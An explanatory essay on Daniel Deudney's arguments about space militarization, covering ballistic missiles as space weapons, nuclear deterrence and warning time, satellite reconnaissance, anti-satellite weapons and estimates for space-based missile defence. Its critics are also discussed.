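# Daniel Deudney on Space Militarization, Orbital Weapons and Nuclear Security

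## Deudney's work and the nuclear ideas behind it

Daniel Deudney is an American political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who writes on nuclear weapons, outer space and the theory of world order. In *Dark Skies* (2020), his book on the consequences of going into space, he argues that the largest effect of space activity so far has been to make a catastrophic nuclear war more likely, because states used rocket technology to build missiles that can carry nuclear warheads between continents in about half an hour. Deudney counts these missiles as space weapons, which most writers do not. In a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, he therefore described the treaties limiting them as the most successful space programme to date, judged by what they have done for human survival. He wants governments to give up large-scale expansion into space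 and to use space for arms control and protecting the Earth.

He came to the subject early. In another interview, Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60* (2013), he described growing up on an island off Georgia and said his father worked for a firm building Moon rockets for NASA. The Navy later dredged the nearby marshes where he had camped and fished, and built a base there for Trident missile submarines. In the late 1970s he worked for Senator John Durkin, according to his profile at the Global Governance Forum, and then joined the Worldwatch Institute, a small environmental think tank in Washington. There he published *Space: The High Frontier in Perspective* (1982) and *Whole Earth Security* (1983), a 96-page paper that he still ranked in 2016 as his second most important work. He ranked *Bounding Power* (2007) first. That book reinterprets Western thought about security and shared the International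 Studies Association's Book of the Decade award. A 2024 chapter, *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, returns to the 1983 paper's programme under the same name.

### Deterrence, first strikes and orbits

A state deters an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain from the attack. Nuclear retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities, so the threat can be frightening even if it is uncertain. But the threatened state must still have weapons left after being attacked. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can fire, and a secure second strike is the ability to retaliate after one.

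Suppose a country keeps 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. About 100 survive, enough to wreck any society on Earth, so the attack makes no sense. If better accuracy raises the chance to 99.5 percent, about five survive, and a missile defence might stop some of those. The attack still looks reckless, but the defender can no longer be sure that the attacker sees it that way. In a crisis, the defender then has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles, and the attacker, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier, which could start a war even if neither government wants one. This is why strategists care about where weapons are and how fast they arrive as well as how many there are, and why the nuclear powers put missiles on submarines, which are hard to find.

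Arms control is the attempt to manage these dangers through agreements between rivals to limit what they build, test or deploy. It does not require disarmament, since a treaty that leaves both sides with thousands of warheads can still make a first strike less tempting.

The difference between passing through space and orbiting the Earth matters for everything Deudney writes about space. An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes, coasts on an arc that may rise more than 1,000 kilometres, and comes down roughly half an hour after launch. At the top of the arc it is higher than many satellites, but it never enters orbit. An object close to the Earth stays in orbit if it moves sideways at about 7.8 kilometres per second, because it then falls at the same rate as the ground curves away beneath it. A long-range missile reaches about 7 kilometres per second,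 so it falls back. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not missiles that only pass through space.

### From the global to the planetary

Deudney uses "geopolitics" to mean the study of how geography and technology together shape politics. *Whole Earth Security* divides its modern history into two eras. The global era, as Deudney explained it in 2016, began when Europeans turned the world ocean into a highway, and it ended with the railway, the steamship, the telegraph, the submarine and the early aeroplane. The planetary era began in the middle of the twentieth century with nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, the opening of orbital space and planet-wide environmental damage. States could already hurt one another at great distances in the global era, but only slowly and with effort, whereas an attack in the planetary era can reach any place from any other in less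 than an hour.

In the 2024 chapter, Deudney says that speed increased by "some four orders of magnitude" from railways to missiles. The increase was only a little over two orders of magnitude, since a fast train in 1900 ran at about 100 kilometres an hour and a long-range missile flies at about 25,000, or 250 times as fast. The error does not undermine his argument, which depends on warning time shrinking to minutes.

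Deudney treats orbital space, where nearly all space activity takes place, as part of the Earth and, in practical terms, as smaller than the atmosphere. He measures distance by travel time. A low satellite circles the world in about ninety minutes, while an airliner would need most of two days. He therefore sees space as a "lid" on a crowded planet, whereas enthusiasts see it as a frontier.

In 1983, Deudney was worried about how much states could now see. Militaries had placed seismic sensors, underwater microphones and satellites around the planet to track objects as they moved through the sea, the air and orbit. He argued, against the many people who welcomed this "transparency revolution", that full transparency would be a disaster for deterrence, because a state that can find every enemy weapon can target them all. The secure second strike depended on one exception, the opacity of seawater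 to light and radio, which hides submarines. By 2016 he saw growing indications that better computing and cheap underwater drones had ended that protection too. He offered no measurements, and the nuclear powers have kept building missile submarines, so their navies do not seem to agree.

In the 1983 paper, Deudney also sorted nuclear strategies by what it would take to start a war under each. Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other whoever shoots first, he thought it would take a major political misjudgment. Under nuclear utilization theories (NUTS), which look for ways to fight with nuclear weapons, a major human error would be enough. He projected a further stage, "destruction-entrusted automatic devices" (DEAD), in which a machine malfunction could start a war. Speed drives this progression, because people are too slow to control the response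 when missiles are minutes away.

### Anarchy, hierarchy and mutual restraint

In international relations, "anarchy" means only that no government stands above the states. Realism, the field's dominant theory, treats anarchy as permanent and holds that states survive it by arming themselves and balancing against the strong. Deudney thinks realists dropped a variable that older writers had, which is how much violence people can do to one another. He calls this violence interdependence and grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense. Anarchy is unpleasant but tolerable when violence interdependence is weak or strong, but when it is intense, people cannot be secure without a common government. Tribes a month's march apart can do without a shared government, for example, but households on one street cannot. Nuclear weapons have made violence interdependence intense across the whole world.

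Many people in the 1940s reasoned this way and concluded that the world needed a single state. The American writer James Burnham wanted the United States to use its early nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. A committee in Chicago drafted a liberal world constitution. The realist Hans Morgenthau held that a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt some loyalty to it. According to Deudney, all of them feared that such a state could become despotic, and none found checks strong enough to rely on.

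Deudney adds that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy, but that a world state cannot form in the usual ways. Historically, he argues, states formed when one group conquered its neighbours or when neighbours united against an outsider. Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival but very hard to conquer one, and humanity has no outside enemy to unite against.

His solution is to separate world government from a world state. *Bounding Power* draws on what he calls republican security theory, a line of thought running from the ancient city republics to the American founders. In Deudney's reading, its main claim is that people are unsafe both without a ruler and under an unchecked one. He places a third arrangement, "negarchy", between anarchy and hierarchy, in which the members bind one another and nobody commands. *The Philadelphian system*, his article on the early United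 States, offers the union from 1787 to 1861 as a working example. The example is awkward because the union, though it held together without becoming a centralized state, eventually broke down in a civil war.

Under Deudney's theory, states should demobilize nuclear weapons and make them slower to use. States have normally sought safety by concentrating, mobilizing and using force. Deudney grants that this worked while violence was scarce and slow, but argues that they need to do nearly the opposite now that it is abundant and fast. The 2024 chapter sketches a union in which neither the members nor any international body holds nuclear weapons ready for use. Members would keep the means to rebuild them at hardened sites under mutual inspection, so they would be able to use the bomb only well after deciding to. More than one authority would have to consent. The union would be confederal, meaning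 that members could leave.

The weakness of an order without a ruler is that it depends almost entirely on states persisting with it. Deudney observes in the same chapter that the United States withdrew from several landmark arms treaties after the Cold War. He blames states for failing to persist with arms control, while critics blame arms control itself. In 2016 he said that he had once expected any use of nuclear weapons to shock governments into reform, but now thought it might set off more arms racing and more nuclear use.

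### Repair, reform and revolution

In the 2024 chapter, Deudney sorts answers to the nuclear problem by how much political change they call for. Repairers think the world order does not need to change. They see the bomb as one more new weapon in a long series, and think states should deploy it in quantity, plan for its use and look for ways to counter it. They distrust arms control, which the strategist Colin Gray called "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Deudney judges that this approach has influenced the policy of nuclear states the most.

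Reformers rely on deterrence and try to make it safer. They worry about accidents, runaway crises and leaders who act irrationally. They want treaties and less threatening forces, but would keep the system of sovereign states. Deudney ranks the turn to deterrence as a moderate reform, though scholars often call it "the nuclear revolution".

Revolutionaries believe the bomb has changed the human relationship with nature so deeply that survival requires an equally large change in world politics, along with the near-complete elimination of nuclear weapons. Deudney calls this family of views nuclear one-worldism. In the chapter he summarizes what its adherents think and states that he is not trying to prove them right, but he also presents the union without a ruler as his own proposal. In the 2013 interview he argued that combining one-worldism with three related schools gives a better answer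 than Cold War strategy did. He is a revolutionary who rejects the world state. Because he sees "shallow" and "deep" arms control as stages of one process, he can also support most of what reformers want as a start.

The case for revolution has gained evidence since the 1980s. Climate scientists found that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", so a large attack might ruin the attacker even if nobody fired back. Historians found that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came closer to nuclear use than people had thought. These findings help show how bad a war would be and how lucky the Cold War was, but they don't establish how likely nuclear use is. Deudney concedes that nobody can confidently estimate that likelihood. His claim that missiles have raised it therefore rests on reasoning about their effects, which are shorter warning and greater fear of a first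 strike. In his review *An Inflection Point for Space* (2022), the nuclear policy scholar George Perkovich, who admired *Dark Skies*, argues that Deudney gives too little weight to the possibility that nuclear deterrence has also reduced conflict among the major powers. If it has, missiles may have contributed to that reduction, and their net effect becomes much harder to judge.

### Three kinds of space expansionism

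Deudney uses the term "space expansionism" for the belief that humanity should, and perhaps inevitably will, expand into space. In *Dark Skies* he divides it into programmes by purpose, and a review in The New Atlantis notes that he attaches the names of famous advocates to them.

Military space expansionism, the programme of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, seeks national security through bombardment, warfare and control in or from space. *In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021) lists its instruments as ballistic missiles, satellites that make forces on the ground more effective, anti-satellite weapons, and orbiting battle stations that could shoot down missiles or attack targets below. Deudney opposes the programme. Some of its supporters hope that one dominant state can come to rule the planet from orbit, and he regards rule by one such state as a catastrophe in its own right.

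Deudney links habitat space expansionism, the goal of building colonies on other worlds and large structures in orbit, to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. He opposes this too, partly because he expects colonies and Earth to end up at war.

Deudney supports planetary security space expansionism, a programme he associates with the writer Arthur C. Clarke and the astronomer Carl Sagan. It uses space for arms control, for watching the Earth and for joint scientific projects between rival states. Perkovich quotes him describing the aim as an "Earth-centered pro-space agenda".

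The categories separate purposes more clearly than machines, since the same machine can serve different purposes. *Whole Earth Security* had already proposed that the sensors then making the arms race more dangerous could serve an alternative security system. A satellite that counts missile silos to verify a treaty can also locate them for targeting. Asteroid defence raises the same difficulty. Deudney wants the spacefaring states to develop it jointly, but a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it, and he warns that it could become the most powerful weapon of mass destruction ever made. As a safeguard, he proposes that states agree not to do such work alone. McKenna replies that the agreement cannot guarantee that no state will defect, and finds the whole project hard to reconcile with Deudney's wish to ban the testing of new weapons.

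## Ballistic missiles as space weapons

Deudney's negative verdict on the Space Age depends mainly on an argument about missiles. In *Dark Skies* it goes like this:

1. Long-range ballistic missiles depend on space for their speed and reach, which makes them space weapons.
2. Any record of what people have done in space should therefore include missiles as well as satellites, probes and astronauts.
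3. Missiles have made nuclear war more likely, and that harm outweighs the benefits of satellites.
4. The record of the Space Age so far is therefore negative.

Deudney starts his argument by defining ballistic missiles as space weapons because they "intrinsically, not incidentally, depend on the unique features of space" (quoted by Whitman Cobb in *Book Reviews*). Whitman Cobb, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, calls this definition contentious and thinks much of the book's case depends on it. Some two hundred pages later, in a passage that Milligan (2024) quotes in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, Deudney states his conclusion and adds that space advocates overlook the harm because they leave missiles out of their accounts.

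### The shared origins of missiles and launchers

The early history supports Deudney. The first long-range ballistic missile was the German V-2, which von Braun's team developed during the Second World War. It carried about a tonne of explosive some 300 kilometres, and Germany fired about 2,800 at England and the Continent. It was a poor weapon, since it often missed by several kilometres and killed only a few people per launch. But with an atomic warhead, a missile could miss by that much and still destroy a city, and no air defence of the time could stop it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union took home V-2 parts and German engineers and began work on rockets that could carry nuclear warheads between continents.

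An intercontinental ballistic missile is very nearly a space launcher. It falls only a little short of orbital speed, and engineers can close most of the gap by replacing the warhead with something lighter. The Soviet R-7, which Sergei Korolev designed to carry a thermonuclear bomb to the United States, made its first successful long-range flight in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. An Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, put John Glenn into orbit in February 1962, while other Atlas missiles stood ready with nuclear warheads.

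Missiles and space launchers later diverged in design. The R-7 and the Atlas burned liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews had to load it shortly before launch. Militaries wanted missiles that could sit for years and still launch within minutes, so they switched to solid fuel or storable liquid propellants. The R-7 served only briefly as a weapon but was used for much longer as a launcher, through the Soyuz rockets descended from it. NASA's Saturn V, which sent astronauts to the Moon, would have been useless as a missile.

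*Not so dark skies*, by the space-settlement advocate Al Globus in The Space Review, relies on this later history. Globus argues that the American space programme did not use intercontinental missiles after its first launchers, and that civilian space work contributed little to missile programmes. He says blaming space settlement for missiles is a little like blaming the car industry for tank warfare.

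The comparison gets the order wrong, because cars existed before tanks, whereas the first space launchers were missiles. The connection also lasted longer than Globus allows. The United States launched satellites on descendants of the Titan missile until 2005, and India based the first stage of its Agni missile on a civilian satellite launcher. Satellites also helped missile builders, which links space activity to nuclear attack whether or not missiles count as space weapons. Brookings (2016) notes that the superpowers used satellites to measure the Earth's gravitational field, largely to make ballistic missiles more accurate. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, and a guidance system that ignores the variation will send the warhead off target.

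Globus's argument about the future is stronger. He says that giving up space settlement would probably not reduce the missile threat. This seems right, since the missiles already exist and states can keep them without space colonies.

### What speed does to warning

The danger Deudney sees in missiles comes mostly from their speed, which a worked example makes clearer. Take a target 10,000 kilometres away, roughly the distance from central Russia to the central United States. If we ignore air resistance and treat the engine burn as instantaneous, the lowest launch speed that will reach it is

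v = v₀ × √(2s / (1 + s))

Here v₀ is 7.9 kilometres per second, the speed of an imaginary orbit at ground level, and s is the sine of half the angle between launch site and target, measured from the Earth's centre. For 10,000 kilometres the angle is about 90 degrees, so s is 0.71 and v is 7.2 kilometres per second, or about 26,000 kilometres an hour. The missile rises to about 1,300 kilometres and lands after 32 minutes. A jet bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes about eleven hours to cover the same distance.

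Space makes the difference because it has almost no air. A bomber has to burn fuel for the whole trip to push through the atmosphere, and drag rises steeply with speed. A missile leaves nearly all of the air behind within a few minutes and can then coast at full speed without burning fuel. In this sense, Deudney calls it "the quintessential space weapon", a phrase that Boston Review quotes along with a speed of roughly 10,000 miles per hour. The missile in the example above averages close to that speed over the ground, though it is moving faster at burnout.

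A leader has only part of the 32 minutes to decide how to respond. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch within a minute or so, but ground radars cannot detect the missile until it rises above their horizon. If officers need until the fifteenth minute to confirm the attack and brief their leader, and the last eight minutes are needed to send the order and launch the country's own missiles from their silos, the leader has nine minutes to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. With the same delays, a leader facing bombers would have more than ten hours. A missile from a submarine 3,000 kilometres offshore would arrive in about 15 minutes, which on these assumptions leaves no time to decide.

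Governments can also recall bombers, but not missiles in flight. The rise in speed was abrupt too. Jet bombers were nine times as fast as trains, and missiles were about 28 times as fast as jet bombers, a total increase of roughly 250-fold.

### Automatic devices

This loss of time led Deudney to project "destruction-entrusted automatic devices" in his 1983 paper. He recalled in 2016 that advances in information technology were making such systems possible at the time.

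People were already debating a milder version, launch on warning, in which a state fires when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. In *Launch On Warning*, published in the magazine of a left-wing scientists' group, Schaefer (1981) called this "the Pentagon's computer game". A Cold War essay in The New York Review of Books compared nuclear war plans with the railway timetables of 1914, which helped to carry Europe into war because generals believed they could not stop a mobilization once it had begun. The 1914 plans took two or three days to unfold, whereas the nuclear plans might take twenty minutes.

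The comparison supports Deudney's argument but also suggests a limit to it. If leaders could lose control of events that moved at the speed of a train, slower weapons would give them more time but would not ensure that they used it well.

The Soviet Union built something close to what Deudney feared. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an excerpt from the book *The New Fire*, describes a system called Dead Hand. If it detected signs of a nuclear attack, it would test its links to the General Staff, the high command in Moscow. If the links worked, it would stay dormant. If it received no reply, it would bypass the normal chain of command and leave the final decision to a fairly junior officer in a bunker. Dead Hand may also have made hasty launches less likely, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason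 to fire on an uncertain warning.

Automation was also a response to bombers. The same excerpt mentions SAGE, a computer network that the United States built in the 1950s to combine data from radar sites, mainly to help fighters find Soviet bombers.

Two well-known false alarms fit Deudney's account. In November 1979, a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet missile attack. In September 1983, a couple of months after his paper came out, Soviet satellites falsely detected five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. People caught the mistake both times, but they had only minutes to do it. As of 2026, no nuclear state has said that it lets a machine order a launch, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision.

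### The dispute over the word

Deudney acknowledges that people almost always use "space weapon" for weapons that are in orbit or that attack things in orbit. Harrison (2020), in *International Perspectives on Space Weapons*, finds little international consensus on what a space weapon is, and sorts the candidates by where they start and where they take effect: Earth to space, space to space, and space to Earth. Each group is split into kinetic and non-kinetic weapons, which makes six categories. None of them is Earth-to-Earth, and Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that the scheme leaves out even a cruise missile that hits a satellite's ground station.

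Harrison classifies weapons by their endpoints, while Deudney classifies them by the medium they must travel through. Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of space warfare who reviewed *Dark Skies*, thinks Deudney's method makes sense logically but not in practice. He observes that an arrow flies through the air, but nobody calls it an air weapon or an expression of airpower.

Deudney's phrase "intrinsically, not incidentally" is a decent reply. An arrow would fly farther without air, although its feathers need air to keep it straight, but an intercontinental missile could not reach its target in half an hour if it had to fly through air the whole way. The same test keeps the definition from becoming too broad. A bomb that steers by satellite navigation also uses space, but it could use a laser instead and remain much the same weapon.

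Bowen's practical worry still applies. If ballistic missiles are space weapons, a government that proposes to "ban space weapons" is proposing to scrap most of the world's nuclear forces. Deudney would welcome that because he wants to abolish ballistic missiles, but diplomats who mean only weapons in orbit need a separate term for those weapons.

Whitman Cobb raises the separate problem that states have never agreed where space begins. Depending on where one draws the line, some lower-flying missiles would not reach space and so would not be space weapons even in Deudney's sense. The two most common proposals are altitudes of 80 and 100 kilometres. Over short distances, a missile on its most efficient path rises to about a quarter of its range, so the choice between them matters for missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 400 kilometres, such as the V-2. Deudney's argument depends on intercontinental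 missiles, which rise more than ten times higher than either line.

Hypersonic gliders are a harder case for Deudney. Whitman Cobb's review opens with a reported Chinese test in which a weapon travelled a long way through space and then released a glider that could carry a nuclear warhead. Other gliders leave their rockets early and cover most of the distance in the upper atmosphere, below both lines, at many times the speed of sound. They would give an opponent about as little time to respond as ballistic missiles do. If they replaced ballistic missiles, the danger would be nearly the same, but the label "space weapon" would fit much less well. This suggests that Deudney's argument depends more on the weapons' speed than on their travel through space.

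Bowen calls the definition the cornerstone of Deudney's negative view of space technology. The claim that the *Space Age* has a bad record does depend on it, but the more important claim, that long-range rockets made nuclear war more likely, does not. Whether rockets count as space weapons affects neither the truth of that claim nor how much it matters.

### Did missiles make nuclear war more likely?

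Bowen's more serious objection is that states can wage nuclear war without intercontinental missiles. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with bombers, and by the late 1950s bombers could have wrecked both superpowers. Deudney can accept this because his claim is about how likely a war is, not whether one is possible. Missiles even made bombers more dangerous. The United States feared that a missile attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air through much of the 1960s, and crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material.

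But a world with only bombers might not be as calm as the eleven-hour flight suggests. The time that matters in a crisis is between detecting an attack and being hit, which depends on sensors as well as speed. A ballistic missile launch is hard to hide, but a stealth bomber or low-flying cruise missile might arrive without warning, and an air force parked on a few dozen runways would be a tempting target for one.

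Submarine-launched ballistic missiles complicate Deudney's argument. They are a mainstay of the secure second strike, so at least some of the weapons he blames for the danger also give both sides a reason to wait. His best answer is that the safety comes from the submarine. Retaliation has to be certain but not quick, so a hidden submarine could retaliate with slow cruise missiles hours later. Accurate ballistic missiles close to an enemy's coast are also well suited to a first strike. But cruise missiles are easier to shoot down and usually have a much shorter range, which would force submarines to operate closer to the enemy. Replacing the ballistic missiles would therefore reduce the fear of sudden attack but also weaken deterrence somewhat.

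Perkovich's objection in Issues in Science and Technology, that nuclear deterrence may have reduced conflict between the major powers, is hard to combine with Bowen's. If bombers could have done most of what missiles did, then missiles are less responsible for both the danger and the peace. A critic cannot treat missiles as replaceable when counting the harm and as essential when counting the benefit, and Deudney cannot do the reverse.

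Testing the causal claim would require comparing the actual world with one in which states had nuclear weapons and aircraft but never developed long-range rockets. A comparison with a world without nuclear weapons would wrongly attribute the dangers of the weapons themselves to rockets. A world without long-range rockets would also have no satellites, so any contribution satellites have made to preventing war would have to be subtracted from the risk attributed to rockets. In the 2024 chapter, Deudney describes nuclear forces as an amalgam of nuclear, transport and information technology. Because the danger comes from the combination, it is hard to say how much of the risk is due to any one of them.

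The historical record cannot settle whether missiles made nuclear war more likely. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 0.5 percent a year with missiles and would have been 0.3 percent without them. Missiles would then have raised the yearly risk by two thirds, a terrible increase. Yet the chance of getting through 65 years without a war would be 72 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second, so the absence of such a war is very little evidence about which case is closer to the truth. Milligan, who doubts that anyone can predict how such a complex system will turn out, thinks Deudney is too confident about where it is heading. It is plausible that missiles raised the risk, because the mechanism is clear and the false alarms are consistent with it. But nobody has measured the size of the effect, and Deudney's verdict holds only if the harm outweighs all the good that satellites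 have done.

It is also unclear how much would follow if Deudney were right. Cody_Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, finds the point about missiles plausible to some degree but asks what purpose it serves. Fenwick guesses that Deudney wants readers to start from the expectation that expansion into space is dangerous. A bad record would be a reason to distrust the usual optimism about space, but it would not show that a new weather satellite or Moon base makes nuclear war more likely, since neither adds missiles to anyone's arsenal.

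## How satellites and orbital weapons affect great-power stability

Satellites can raise or lower the risk of nuclear war even if no country builds more missiles. If a government can use them to locate a rival's nuclear forces, the rival has to worry about losing those forces in a first strike. Satellite images can also calm a government that has overestimated the threat from a rival.

Satellite reconnaissance had both stabilizing and destabilizing effects in 1961. American officials had feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but photographs from the first Corona spy satellites helped show that the Soviets had very few intercontinental missiles. This removed a reason for panic, but it also made a first strike look feasible. During that year's Berlin crisis, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, studied how a small force of bombers might destroy Soviet nuclear forces on the ground.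 President Kennedy did not use the plan.

### Reconnaissance and hidden forces

Deudney warned in 1983 that sensors were leaving nuclear forces nowhere to hide except under the sea. The warning applies most to satellites that watch almost continuously, since those that pass over only occasionally can verify a treaty without threatening mobile missiles much. An inspector counting a country's launchers can work from a month-old photograph, but an attacker has to know where each launcher will be when the warhead lands. If a missile truck can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction and the warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive, a photograph that was three hours old at launch leaves an area of about 62,000 square kilometres where the truck could be. With a six-minute-old photograph, the area shrinks to about 1,800 square kilometres, and an attacker willing to use a few dozen warheads on one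 truck might destroy it.

Submarines are harder to find. In 2016, Deudney worried that computing and cheap underwater drones were exposing them, but later research gives this only limited support. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies in this debate and found that only one, using AI to process the sounds that passive sonar picks up, could improve detection. Sanchez regards the improvement as evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Fluid Foundations*, a paper on ocean sensing, is more cautious, arguing that civilian needs such as climate research are driving advances that could make the sea more transparent than ever.

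Even good sensors would threaten some countries more than others. An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines would find all ten only about 35 percent of the time. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine at sea, so the same attacker would have a 90 percent chance of finding Britain's whole hidden force.

Bowen objects that Deudney overlooks how satellites help to keep the peace through monitoring, treaty verification and early warning of missile launches. Bowen considers space technology neither inherently stabilizing nor destabilizing. The Cold War false alarms support this view, since raw data from satellites and radars helped officers to dismiss the 1979 alarm, while satellites caused the one in 1983. Deudney also wants to use satellites for verification, so he and Bowen disagree mainly about how much satellites have helped to keep the peace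 so far.

### Attacks on satellites

A government planning a first strike would have good reason to attack its enemy's satellites first. The enemy would lose sensors that detect missile launches and links that carry orders to distant forces, so its retaliation would be slower and less certain. But the enemy knows this too, and if its early-warning satellites stop working during a crisis, it can't easily tell whether missiles are already on the way and may have only minutes to decide whether to fire its own.

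American early-warning satellites detect shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear missiles. In a war over Taiwan, China might blind one of these satellites to protect a conventional attack, and Washington might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Separate satellites for nuclear warning would reduce this danger, but they would be expensive, and China would have to believe that they did nothing else.

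Some anti-satellite weapons help protect second-strike forces. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a 2026 study by Lair, Lewis and Stein for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes Peresvet, a Russian laser that shields mobile missiles by dazzling reconnaissance satellites. Russia's defence minister said in 2019 that at least five missile divisions had it. If transparency is as dangerous as Deudney believes, a laser that only hid missiles would make deterrence safer. But the same laser could damage early-warning satellites, and outside observers could not be sure how its owner would use it. McKenna notes that Deudney favours restraints on anti-satellite weapons.

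The most indiscriminate way to attack satellites is to explode a nuclear weapon in space. On 9 July 1962, the United States set off a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Honolulu, about 1,400 kilometres away. The Earth's magnetic field then trapped electrons from the explosion and carried them around the planet, so even satellites far from the blast passed through the radiation repeatedly. At least six failed, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and the communications satellite Telstar, which was launched after the test.

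American officials believe that Russia is working on a weapon of this kind. They first discussed it publicly in February 2024, and Russia has denied it. In September 2026, Lair and colleagues still described the intelligence as pointing to an active programme to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit, which is not evidence that one is already there. In February 2026, North Korea's ruling party also set a goal of developing "special assets" against satellites, and Lair and colleagues would not be surprised if these included a nuclear-armed missile.

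A nuclear explosion in low orbit would damage Russian and Chinese satellites too, so it makes most sense for a state that expects to lose the contest in space anyway. Large constellations make such an attack more appealing. Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, has about 10,500 satellites, far too many to shoot down one by one, but a single explosion could disable many of them. The United States could probably still detect a missile attack immediately afterwards, because its main early-warning satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up. Even so, a government whose rival had just used a nuclear weapon would find it hard to assume that the rival would not escalate further.

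### Who would control low orbit?

Deudney also worries about a state gaining control of space. In 2016, he argued that any state able to command Earth orbit and "shoot down" from it would be the dominant military power on the planet and, in practice if not in law, its sovereign. According to McKenna, Deudney calls a plan for a net of orbiting interceptors "starkly utopian" in *Dark Skies* and predicts that other states would physically disrupt it or build their own.

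McKenna compares this with *Astropolitik* (2002), in which the American strategist Everett Dolman argues that the United States should take control of low orbit. Dolman adapts the naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan's argument that sea power came from controlling the narrow passages on trade routes. Low orbit is such a passage, since anything going farther into space has to cross it. Dolman wants the United States to leave the treaties that restrict it in space, put lasers and other weapons in orbit, and act as a gatekeeper that lets others through for trade.

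Dolman has a strong case if weapons in orbit are coming anyway. The technology is spreading, and a treaty lasts only as long as it suits its members. The first state to control low orbit could then destroy any rocket a rival launched to challenge it, so a country that declined to compete would leave the position to someone else. Dolman would prefer the United States to hold it, because he thinks its constitutional checks make it "the least likely of all potential candidates to misuse its power". The United States could also shoot down missiles that other countries fired at one another. McKenna has some sympathy with this and thinks even a space-based American empire might spread democratic values and prevent wars.

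However, the United States would first have to build the system, and Deudney's case is strongest about this period. Russia and China already have nuclear weapons, and they would see the United States building something that might permanently take away their ability to retaliate. Their best chance to stop it would be before it was finished. They would only have to keep destroying satellites faster than the United States could replace them, not win a war in space. This is easier than it sounds, because lifting a kilogram to 400 kilometres takes only about a ninth of the energy needed to put it into orbit at that height. McKenna agrees with Deudney that trying to build the system could bring the world to the brink of war.

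The American checks and balances that Dolman trusts are also less reassuring to people in other countries, because they restrain American officials on behalf of American voters. McKenna cites Jonathan Havercroft and Raymond Duvall's objection that most of the world's people would have no say.

Control of orbit might also give a state less power than either writer supposes. Interceptors built to hit missiles above the atmosphere could not stop bombers or cruise missiles, so a rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation. A satellite in low orbit cannot stay above one place the way soldiers on a hill stay above a valley, though both writers describe orbit as "high ground". It passes over in a few minutes and then spends most of its time elsewhere.

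### Why a shield in orbit takes thousands of satellites

This motion matters greatly for Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. His order called for space-based interceptors that would destroy missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A burning rocket is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads and decoys, but the boost phase lasts only about three minutes for a solid-fuel missile and four or five for a liquid-fuel one.

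Lair and colleagues estimated the number of interceptors with a method that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. It amounts to

N = M × 4R² sin L / (v(t − d) + p)²

M is the number of missiles fired together, R is the Earth's radius, and L is the highest latitude the defence must cover. The interceptor flies at speed v, the missile burns for time t, the defence takes time d to react, and p is the radius of the launch area. The expression in the bottom line, before squaring, is the greatest distance from which an interceptor can arrive in time. The formula compares the circle an interceptor can reach with the much larger band of the Earth over which the satellites must spread.

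One of China's missile fields, near Hami, has 110 silos within about 25 kilometres of its centre. If its missiles burn for 190 seconds, the defence reacts in 30 seconds, and the interceptors fly at 4 kilometres per second, an interceptor can be up to 4 × 160 + 25 = 665 kilometres away and still reach a missile in time. Only about one satellite in 248 is that close at any moment, so stopping all 110 missiles takes about 27,300 satellites, with no spare interceptors in case one misses.

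Because the distance is squared, a missile that burns out faster greatly increases the number of satellites the defence needs. If the missiles burned for only 100 seconds, the defence would need nearly 1,200 satellites for each missile. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a solid-fuel missile could burn out this quickly while weighing only 5 percent more.

Other studies reach similarly large numbers. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego's *Golden Dome* (2025) gives figures from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study that Lamb chaired and Grego co-chaired. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, made its own calculation in May 2026, and TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes it at length.

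| Source | Missiles fired together | Interceptors in orbit | Interceptors per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and Grego | 4 North Korean, liquid fuel | at least 1,600 | 400 |
| Lamb and Grego | 10 North Korean, solid fuel | about 40,000 | 4,000 |
| TWZ, quoting CBO | 10 from a regional adversary | 7,800 | 780 |
| Lair and colleagues | 110 Chinese, solid fuel | 27,319 | 248 |
| Lair and colleagues | 34 Russian, liquid fuel | 2,646 | 78 |

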